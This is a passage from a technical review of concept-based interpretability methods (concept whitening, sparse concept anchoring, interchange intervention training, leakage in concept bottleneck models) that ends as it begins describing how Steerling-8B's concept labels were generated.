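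Chen and colleagues also checked whether a loss on the concept labels would separate the concepts without whitening. They divided the average similarity between examples of different concepts by the average similarity between examples of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network, 0.85 in one trained to classify the concepts along assigned axes, and 0.35 in one with concept whitening.

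The training doesn't force later layers to use a concept's axis. To find out whether they do, Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on an axis among the test pictures and measured how much the loss grew. Shuffling the values on the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms.

### Whitening correlated concepts

To see what whitening can and cannot separate, suppose the 20 photographs of horses and pastures are both the main dataset and the concept examples. The layer has one neuron for "horse" and one for "pasture", and their activations have a correlation of 0.8.

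The table gives the whitened and rotated activations. In two of the columns, only the concept "horse" has an assigned axis. In the last column, "pasture" also has one.

| Photographs | Number | Horse axis, "horse" only | Free axis, "horse" only | Horse axis, both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on pasture | 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Horse elsewhere | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 9 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
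| Empty pasture | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2.24 |

When "horse" is the only concept, the value on its axis is 1 for every horse and −1 for every other photograph, whatever the ground. For the same photographs, the difference of means was (1, 0.8), a direction with a large pasture component.

The free axis has a mean of zero both for photographs with horses and for those without, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier using this axis can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But its four values are all different, and a nonlinear layer could use them to identify exactly which photographs show a horse. Removing correlations between axes therefore does not confine a concept to one of them.

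Giving "pasture" its own axis makes the horse axis worse. After whitening, the average horse photograph and the average pasture photograph still have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the two axes must be perpendicular. The best compromise makes the horse axis "horse minus half of pasture". Horses on pasture then score 0.75 on it and horses elsewhere score 2.24, so the score also depends on whether the horse is on pasture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest assigning groups of correlated axes to general topics.

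*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces such groups, mainly to make use of incomplete labels. A group of axes might stand for the colour of a bird's nape, with some axes given specific labels, such as "red nape", and others left free. Training turns the "red nape" axis towards photographs with that label. If a photograph is labelled only "nape", training turns whichever axis in the group already responds to it most. All axes must still be perpendicular, so the compromise in the last column can still occur.

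The researchers gave the network labels for black, green, red and white napes and included blue-naped birds with only the general label. The free axis came to respond most to blue-naped birds. But the axis for green napes also responded to birds in front of green leaves.

Barton and colleagues compared methods by measuring how often a picture containing a concept scores higher on that concept's axis than a picture without it, where 0.5 is chance. With 36 bird concepts in the seventh layer of ResNet18, their method scored 0.82, plain concept whitening 0.67 and a concept bottleneck 0.77. They call this measure purity, but it tests only how well an axis detects its concept, not whether the axis also encodes other information. The comparison may also put the bottleneck at a disadvantage, because Koh and colleagues placed it near the end of the network, where attributes should be easier to recognise.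 On everyday objects, the new method's advantage over plain whitening largely disappeared in the deeper layers.

*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses plain concept whitening in a network for materials science, so the method isn't limited to photographs.

### Sparse concept anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use concept labels to train the earlier layers too, but need very few labels. They tested the idea on small autoencoders for colours. The encoder takes a colour's amounts of red, green and blue, turns them into four or five numbers, and scales these to give a vector *z* of length 1. The decoder then reconstructs the colour from *z*.

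Before training, the researchers chose the direction *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0) for "red". The training loss combines several terms:

- The reconstruction error applies to all colours.
- A separation term, the average of (*z*·*z*′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours, spreads them out. It is about 0.37 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99 but almost zero at 0.9, so it affects only colours that nearly coincide.
- An anchor term, 1 − *z*·*v*, applies only to examples labelled "red" and pulls them towards *v*.
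- In some of the experiments, a similar term pulls examples labelled "vibrant" towards the plane of the first two numbers, where the hues then form a colour wheel.

About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the label "red", but the samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. The labels were assigned at random, but never to a colour without any red in it. Pure red received the label 8% of the time, and similar colours received it less often. The experiment therefore shows that anchoring can work when most labels are missing, but it does not test labels that are badly wrong.

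After training, Fraser and Wielopolski tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts part of the activations' component along *v* while the network runs. It acts only on colours that point towards *v*, and more strongly the closer they are to *v*. Weight ablation permanently sets all weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The table shows how much each edit increased the reconstruction error, which was 0.00 for every listed colour before the edit.

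| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | Suppression, reserved dimension | Ablation, reserved dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, a decoder that produced medium grey for every red input would have an error of 0.25, and one that produced random colours would average 0.33.

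In the basic design, ablation damaged cyan as much as red. The network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same axis, although nobody had labeled cyan. Suppression did not damage cyan because cyan's representation points away from *v*.

To reserve the first dimension for red, the researchers trained another design with five latent numbers and two repulsion terms that apply to every colour. One term penalises any use of the first dimension, and the other pushes colours away from the direction opposite to red. The labelled examples still pull red towards *v*. Repulsion is stronger early in training, to clear the dimension, and the anchor term is stronger later. With this design, ablation removed red without harming cyan.

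The figures in the table come from favourable runs. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each design, shortlisted those with the best trade-offs, and reported the one in which a colour's similarity to red best predicted the damage. They measured this with *R*², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. Across all 60 runs, *R*² averaged 0.95 for suppression in the basic design, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For ablation with the reserved dimension, it averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so permanently deleting a concept was less reliable than the table suggests.

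Colours are also an unusually easy domain. A vector of four numbers whose length is fixed at 1 has three free values, as many as a colour has, so the network has room for everything it needs to store. Red has an obvious definition and an obvious opposite, which a concept like sarcasm lacks. The autoencoder has to use its information about red to reconstruct red, whereas a classifier could leave an anchored concept unused if it didn't help with the task.

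Even in this setting, Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked well, so they had to adjust them by hand during training. They haven't tested language models, where they warn that information could bypass the anchored layer through the connections that carry activations around each layer, and that many anchored concepts could compete with one another. After red is deleted, a red input produces an unusually small activation before scaling, which could reveal to an attacker that something is missing.

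### Training a concept's causal role

The anchor loss trains a variable to contain a concept. Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), also trains how the variable affects the network's answer. It builds a training objective from the swaps described earlier as a test. The developer writes a simple program for the task and assigns each of its variables to a group of neurons. Training then makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the program's.

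The loss for a variable *V* assigned to the neurons *N* is

Σ<sub>base, source</sub> Loss(program's answer after swapping *V*, network's answer after swapping *N*).

The error signal flows back through both runs, so the layers below the swap learn from the base and from the source.

A network can give correct answers even when its hidden units have the wrong roles. Consider a small network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. One hidden unit computes 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂, and the other computes 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. The network answers "true" if the two units sum to more than 1. For (1, 1) the sum is 1.05, and the network is right on all four possible inputs.

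Suppose the hidden units are meant to store *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we copy the first unit's value from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both units now stand for 1, and the program predicts "true". But the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". It had relied on the extra contributions of 0.05. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%.

After one training step, the larger weights are about 0.50 and 0.55, the threshold is about 0.95, and all 32 swaps succeed. The small weights are still 0.05, and the first unit's value still varies slightly with *x*₂, although this no longer changes any answer. Interchange training can therefore give a variable the right role without removing other information from the unit that holds it.

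Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, the loss is rarely zero, and nobody can test every pair of photographs. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses the objective to explain classifiers, calls the match between program and network guaranteed, but the guarantee holds only if the loss is zero for every pair.

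In the image experiment, each input shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, a 2 selects the top-right digit and an 8 selects the bottom-right. The program has one variable for each digit, assigned to the matching quarter of an early layer. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions, such as a 1 in the top right, and the test used these missing combinations.

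| Training | Correct answers | Swaps with the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| With labels for all four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and digit labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Extra pictures with rearranged digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training, swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Concept labels alone taught the network to represent every digit in its assigned quarter, but this did not help. Most of the success of interchange training seems to come from swaps *between* positions. For example, copying the activation for a 1 from the bottom left to the top right trains the later layers on a combination that no training picture contains. Interchange training failed without such swaps, and rearranging the pictures worked nearly as well as interchange training with them.

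A language experiment shows more clearly that a network can solve a task perfectly without using the intended variable. BERT was trained to decide how two sentences are logically related, and the intended variable, taken from a program for the task, was the relation between their verb phrases. Training on additional sentences produced perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. With interchange training, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100% when the variable was in the sixth layer or later, so this training can make a network use the intended variable.

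In a harder task, a network had to follow written commands in a grid world. For new combinations involving size, it was right 41.7% of the time after ordinary training, 39.5% with concept labels, 65.7% with interchange training and 74.8% with both. For movements in new directions, it was right only 14.7% of the time, even with both.

Interchange training also makes the same kind of swap a fairer test, because the later layers have learned to respond correctly to the unusual states that swaps create.

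The method's main requirement is that the developer can write the program. If a developer cannot specify how "sarcasm" should affect the next word, there is no target for the swap. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this method with one in which the network has to discover its own functional organisation. The pairs of inputs must also separate the concept from features that occur with it. If every horse in the training data stands on pasture and no other photograph shows pasture, a variable that tracks grass passes every horse swap.

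### What each method guarantees

All four methods fix in advance which units, axis or direction should hold a concept. In the table, "by construction" means that a property follows from the architecture or a constraint, whatever the network learns. "Encouraged" means that the training rewards the property but may fail to produce it.

| Claim | Concept bottleneck | Concept whitening | Sparse anchoring | Interchange training |
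|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Encouraged by the concept loss | Encouraged, if the layer already contains the concept | Encouraged by the anchor term | Encouraged, because swaps fail without it |
| Correctness | Encouraged as far as the labels distinguish the concept from its correlates | Same as for the bottleneck | Same as for the bottleneck | Encouraged as far as the input pairs distinguish them |
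| Use | By construction, the output depends only on the concept units, but it may ignore any one of them | Not encouraged | Not encouraged beyond what the task needs | Encouraged directly, and exact if the loss is zero on all pairs |
| Purity | Not enforced, and joint training can reward leakage | Axes are uncorrelated by construction, but may carry other information | Encouraged only by the repulsion terms | Extra information may remain, but training discourages it from affecting the output |
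| Confinement | By construction, no route to the output avoids the concept layer, but other concept units may hold a copy | Not encouraged, and nonlinear copies can remain on other axes | Encouraged for labelled examples | Encouraged only for copies that affect the output |
| Coverage | By construction, the whole output passes through named units, though leakage can add unnamed information | Not encouraged | Not encouraged | Encouraged, as far as the program describes the whole task |

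## Does a trained concept unit carry only its own concept?

A concept bottleneck model computes its output only from named units, but this does not limit what other information those units carry. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, both of which have wings. Its "wings" unit outputs 0.95 for every bird of the first species and 0.75 for every bird of the second. Both values are above 0.5, so the unit classifies wings with 100% accuracy. But the next layer can also identify the species with 100% accuracy by using a threshold of 0.85. Its accuracy would be only 50% if it received the true wings label instead, because that label is "yes" for every bird.

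This leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose a user sees wings on a bird of the second species and confirms them. The usual procedure replaces the unit's output with a typical "yes" value, here 0.95, which makes the model name the first species. If the user confirms the wings in every photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every confirmation is true.

### How to measure leakage

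Mutual information, I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With two equally common species, uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. Knowing the output of the "wings" unit removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing the true "wings" label removes none.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing two kinds of leakage. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉ*<sub>i</sub> the output of its unit, and *Y* the correct answer to the task.

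- Task leakage means that I(*Ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*) > I(*C*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*). The unit contains more information about the answer than the true label does, which in the example is 1 bit compared with 0.
- Inter-concept leakage means that I(*Ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *C*<sub>j</sub>) > I(*C*<sub>i</sub>; *C*<sub>j</sub>) for some other concept *j*. If only the first species has a curved beak, the "wings" unit also contains 1 bit about "curved beak", and the true "wings" label contains none.

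A third measure looks at the whole model. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy,

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, 0).

For the two species, Λ is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

The measures can disagree. If the model also has a "curved beak" unit, the true labels identify the species, so the best possible accuracy is 100% and Λ is zero, even though the "wings" unit still leaks 1 bit. Comparing mutual information can also miss leakage, because a unit that often misjudges its own concept loses information about the answer, and this loss can hide an equal amount of leaked information. Real units output continuous values or whole vectors, for which researchers can only estimate mutual information.

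### Why an accurate unit can still leak

Two papers described the problem in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues introduced the bottleneck. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and found that a concept predictor can be accurate while relying on parts of the picture that don't show the concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept scores let the rest of the network use information about other concepts or the task.

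*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss encourages a unit to encode everything about its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly.

Joint training can even favour leakage, as the example of the two species shows. With the logarithmic loss, an output of 0.95 for a bird with wings gives a concept loss of 0.05, and an output of 0.75 gives 0.29. Outputting 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other therefore raises the average concept loss by 0.12 compared with outputting 0.95 for both. But a model that can't tell the species apart has a task loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, while one that can has almost none. With equal weights on the two losses,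 leakage thus gives a much lower total loss. Raising the weight of the concept loss mainly makes the gap between the two outputs smaller. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.94 raise the average concept loss by only 0.005, and later layers can magnify the difference.

Sequential training does not reward the gap, because the concept part is trained first, without the species labels. The gap can still arise by accident, for example if the second species usually folds its wings, and the second part can then learn to use the gap. In independent training, the second part is trained on the true concept labels, so it cannot learn what 0.75 means. This agrees with a finding by Margeloiu and colleagues, reported in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour. Even then, the saliency maps suggested that the concept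 predictions often did not depend on meaningful parts of the image.

A layer of concept scores can leak much more information than a single unit. Many recent bottlenecks take image features *f*(*x*) from a pretrained network, multiply them by a matrix *W*<sub>c</sub> to get concept scores, and multiply the scores by a second matrix *W*<sub>f</sub> to get the classes. The result, *W*<sub>f</sub>*W*<sub>c</sub>*f*(*x*), is a linear classifier on the original features. If there are as many independent concept scores as features, the second matrix can undo the first, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law. Both versions still correctly classified more than 85% of the pictures in ImageNet100, a dataset of everyday objects. The researchers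 add a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that the two matrices no longer combine into one, but a nonlinear unit can still distinguish species by outputting 0.95 for one and 0.75 for another.

### Low leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark with known concepts and a known rule that connects them to the answer. A program draws robots with nine yes-or-no body parts, and models sort the robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The feet are either pointy or flat, but come in ten subtypes. The training pictures contain only six of these, so human annotators would plausibly list those six as concepts and miss the general distinction between pointy and flat.

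The researchers trained four architectures on this incomplete list of 12 concepts. The standard bottleneck outputs one number per concept. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector, which leaves more room for other information. A probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept as a distribution over such vectors. An energy-based model learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together. The leakage scores below are averages over concepts or pairs of concepts, from a single training run.

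| Architecture | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model gets an almost perfect purity score, but only because it predicts the robot's type from the image rather than from its concepts. Its answer doesn't depend on its concept predictions until a user corrects one, so nothing rewards those predictions for containing extra information. The score is evidence that the concept predictions are pure, but it is not evidence that the model reasons through its concepts.

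A second test checks whether a model relies on leakage. The researchers intervened on each model by replacing its concept answers with the same answers rounded to "yes" or "no". This leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so a model that used only those answers would keep its accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots they intervened on. It covers the 12 concepts that annotators would list and 12 that a language model wrote. For the second set, the standard bottleneck is a "label-free" version, which gets its concept labels from a vision-language model instead of people.

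| Architecture | Annotators' concepts, own answers | Annotators' concepts, true answers | Machine-written concepts, own answers | Machine-written concepts, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0 | +27.7 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Concept embedding model | −18.0 | +9.3 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | −17.7 | −6.7 | −17.1 | −15.3 |
| Energy-based model | −6.0 | +3.5 | −42.3 | −42.9 |

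With the annotators' concepts, the standard bottleneck loses nothing when its scores are rounded. The scores leak a little extra information, but the model's second part was trained on true labels and does not depend on it. With machine-written concepts, replacing the model's scores with correct answers does about as much harm as replacing them with its own answers, so the harm comes from overwriting the scores, not from the new values. An intervention makes the energy-based model switch from the image to the concepts, so its 42-point loss mostly reflects how poorly the concepts predict without the image. Skirzyński and colleagues' conclusion that these models rely on leakage is therefore too narrow for the energy-based model.

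The same thing happened with real photographs. On 25 species from CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, correcting every concept lowered a label-free bottleneck's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one run. On a skin lesion dataset, where results were averaged over several runs, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 68.8% with label-free concepts and raised it from 69.0% to 83.8% with clinicians' concepts.

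### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Most claims about bottlenecks rest on CUB. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examines what its accuracy figures mean. Koh and colleagues made species-level labels by majority vote, and these agree with the original annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but often a leg or tail isn't visible, or a female has different plumage from the male. A model that reaches 95% concept accuracy on the species-level labels must therefore predict some attributes that the photograph does not show.

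The researchers then trained classifiers on only the original annotations, 112 yes-or-no answers for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while many published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is a rough reference, not an upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and a model may detect details that the annotator missed.

The surplus-accuracy measure also depends on the choice of labels. A standard bottleneck trained on the original annotations reached 58.2% accuracy, a surplus of about 21 points over the reference. With species-level labels, a species can be identified by looking up which one has the given list of attributes. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is then 100%, so no model can have a surplus.

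Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the models bypass their concept scores by training linear probes to predict the species from the scores alone, first as continuous numbers and then rounded to "yes" or "no".

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
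| Standard bottleneck, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model with labels for each photograph achieves 67.5% accuracy, but the concept scores a user can inspect support only 52.2%. A probe on the model's internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors behind them. The standard bottleneck has smaller accuracy gaps, which are harder to interpret because its second part was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not.

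However, most of the species information is in the scores themselves, so the audit restricted what each score could depend on. In one series of models, every concept had its own weights, and training used only species-level concept labels. With an ordinary ResNet50, which combines information from the whole picture, a probe identified the species of 72% of the birds from the concept scores. This fell to 43% when each score depended on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species identification from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

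Saralajew and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that, when the scores can't carry extra information, they contain about as much information as the annotations do. The comparison is loose, because the 37.5% reference comes from annotations of individual photographs, while the 43% model learned species-level labels, which could in principle support 100%. The same restricted design reached 25% when trained on the original annotations. Small patches also make some concepts harder to detect, and the researchers warn that changing the network may change more than the patch size. The experiments do establish that a large part of the usual accuracy depends on evidence spread over the whole bird.

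Even a restricted score can depend on the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence for a concept lay near the correct body part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model mostly inferred wing, body and tail attributes from the head, because the head is the easiest way to recognise the species and the species determines every label. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but they remained low for tail concepts (8%) and leg concepts (4%).

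Finally, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area, although 19% of the species predictions changed. A user who looks at the wing and corrects a wing concept's score is therefore changing a number that depends little on the wing. Such a score fails on correctness as well as purity, and measures that only compare scores with labels would not detect this.

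### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the next layer receives it. In the example of the two species, both outputs become 1 and the leak disappears. Galliamov and colleagues report that switching from continuous to binary concepts lowered a jointly trained bottleneck's accuracy on CUB from 70.8% to 65.0%, while an ordinary network reached 91.9%. Rounding also removes only the information carried by the size of a score. When the models had learned species-level labels, the audit's probes still identified about 69% of the birds from rounded scores, because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify a species. Independent training with continuous scores reduced accuracy slightly more than rounding did, to 63.9%.

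Information penalties are meant to remove extra information from the scores during training. Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(*Z*<sub>j</sub>; *X* | *C*<sub>j</sub>), the information that the unit *Z*<sub>j</sub> contains about the input *X* beyond the true value of its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance of the unit's raw score from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The two species' scores of 0.95 and 0.75 correspond to raw scores of 2.94 and 1.10, whose squared distances from 3 are 0.004 and 3.6, so the penalty pushes the second species' score up towards the first's. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every raw score. If the two species' raw scores still differed by 0.1, later layers could use the difference to identify the species correctly only about 52% of the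 time.

The same targets, 3 and −3, are also the values to enter when a user corrects a concept. Ordinary bottlenecks use percentiles of past scores, which may come from birds that differ in much more than the concept. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models enforce a real bottleneck and are easier to interpret and correct than existing alternatives. However, the penalty is one of three terms that training has to balance, so it discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out. Like the other training methods, it also can't separate a concept from something that always accompanies it in the training data.

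Galliamov and colleagues use a broader penalty, on all the information the concept layer contains about the input, while still rewarding information about the answer. On CUB, one version raised the accuracy of the jointly trained continuous bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%, and that of the independently trained binary one from 64.4% to 68.9%. They describe the improvement as consistent, but on a dataset of animals the same version lowered the binary model's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%. They also report substantially less leakage, but their objective alone does not explain why task leakage should fall. The leaked bit about the two species adds one bit to both the penalised quantity and the rewarded one, so leaking it still improves the objective whenever the penalty's weight is below 1. A larger weight would start to remove information about the concept as well, a problem that the narrower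 penalty of Almudévar and colleagues avoids.

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the connections instead. The developer draws a graph of which concepts may affect which outputs, and the network keeps only those connections. In their clothing example, "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "top", so a leak in a shoe concept can't affect the "T-shirt" output. This requires someone who knows the right graph, and it doesn't prevent leaks through the connections that remain. "Pullover" and "shirt" also depend on "top", so a "top" unit could still leak which garment it is by outputting a different value for each of the three.

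The opposite approach is to give the extra information its own route, a side channel of a few unnamed units. If later layers can read the species from these units, training is less likely to encode it in the "wings" unit. But part of the output no longer depends on named concepts, so Tapli and colleagues reject side channels and instead train their bottleneck to imitate an ordinary classifier. Kalampalikis and colleagues keep an optional side channel but penalise reliance on it. They report that the side channel raises accuracy to the level of an ordinary network when concepts are missing.

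### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles needs information about scales. If nobody labelled scales, a bottleneck without leakage can't use them, even when the photograph shows them clearly. In the notation above, I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is greater than zero, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a practical model has to let this information through, since users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy.

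On this view, whether leakage is harmful depends on where the information goes. One of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage is that each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction overwrites and a part that it leaves unchanged.

- Sufficiency: the remainders together contain the information about the answer that the concept labels lack.
- Localisation: given everything else in the representation, the part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the answer as the true label adds to the other labels.

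The second condition rules out a full copy of "wings" in the remainder. If there were one, the overwritten part would be redundant, and correcting it might not change the output.

The original "wings" unit fails the first condition because a correction overwrites the number that contains the species. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after every concept is set to its true value. In the example, this gives the unit the same value for both species, so the model can reduce the loss only by storing the species somewhere that corrections don't overwrite. The extra step made a concept embedding model take about 10% longer to train.

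Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB using only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had a very large side channel of 500 unnamed units beside its 22 concept units. The comparison model was an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks little.

| | Independent bottleneck | 500 unnamed units and the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept detection (50% is chance) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

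The leaky model was also more accurate on average across different numbers of corrected concepts, though it had started far ahead. Its accuracy rose with corrections, which had barely changed the accuracy of such models without the new loss. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, entering the true concept values into 22 chosen neurons during training. Each neuron came to detect its concept fairly well, at 80.8% on the same scale, and corrections improved the output. The proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction is entered is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis because nobody can yet measure localisation directly in representations this large.

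These results refute the claim that leakage *necessarily* makes a model unresponsive to corrections. The argument about interpretability is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two runs of the independent bottleneck. Without the new loss, only 2.0 matched. But 500 smaller weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the 26 points of extra accuracy indicate that the unnamed units determine many of the answers.

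Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leaky models are no worse in this respect, because no bottleneck with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a bird's species, which an incomplete list cannot do, with explaining the model's answer. In a bottleneck without leakage, the concept values determine the model's answers, including its many mistakes. In terms of the six claims, a leaky model can have pure concept units and still have low coverage, because much of its output depends on unnamed units.

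The defence therefore holds for a doctor or birdwatcher who works with pictures similar to the training data and wants accurate answers, a partial explanation and the ability to correct concepts. Saralajew and colleagues accept it for these uses, but ask developers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The defence does not hold for an auditor who needs to establish that a diagnosis did not depend on the hospital's scanner, since any of the 500 unnamed units might contain information about the scanner.

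It also doesn't cover unfamiliar data. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make corrections fail when the data change and can help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but sets both aside as general problems of neural networks. In the robot test set, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that was absent from training. The concept embedding model's vectors still contained the missing concept, since a probe trained on robots with the new feet could tell pointy from flat 99% of the time. But probes trained on the familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones, depending on the training run. The leaked information was therefore in a form that a model trained on the old robots could not reliably use.

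## Can a language model be pretrained on concept labels, and at what cost?

People labelled the images for the X-ray and bird bottleneck models, which used ten and 112 concepts respectively. A language model learns from billions of passages on every subject, far too many for people to label. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs had other models write the labels, then used them to pretrain Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs presents it as the first model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. The technical report is also by Guide Labs, and the same team designed the model, the concept labels and the measurements.

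### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

The concept library is called Atlas. The team built it in three stages:

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic texts, mathematics, code and question-answer exchanges) and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, received the tags "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". This produced about 14 million different tags.
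2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. After dropping about 17,000 incoherent clusters, they had Mistral-Small name the others and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and used it to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe content, and about 80 describe tone.

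The labels became less accurate at each stage. Mistral-Small also judged the labels, rating how well each one fits its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the small model's labels for new chunks 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the small model's labels. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of at least 2 as a success, but the judge's instructions define 2 as a tangential relation or a surface-level mention. People rated small samples about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, so the labels may be somewhat better than these averages suggest.

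### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can invent a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, and then approve of that name when asked to judge it. To check for this, the team showed people the words most typical of each concept. They ranked words by

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*),

which compares a word's frequency in chunks with the concept to its frequency overall. If "stirrup" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about riding and one in a million overall, its lift is 1,000.

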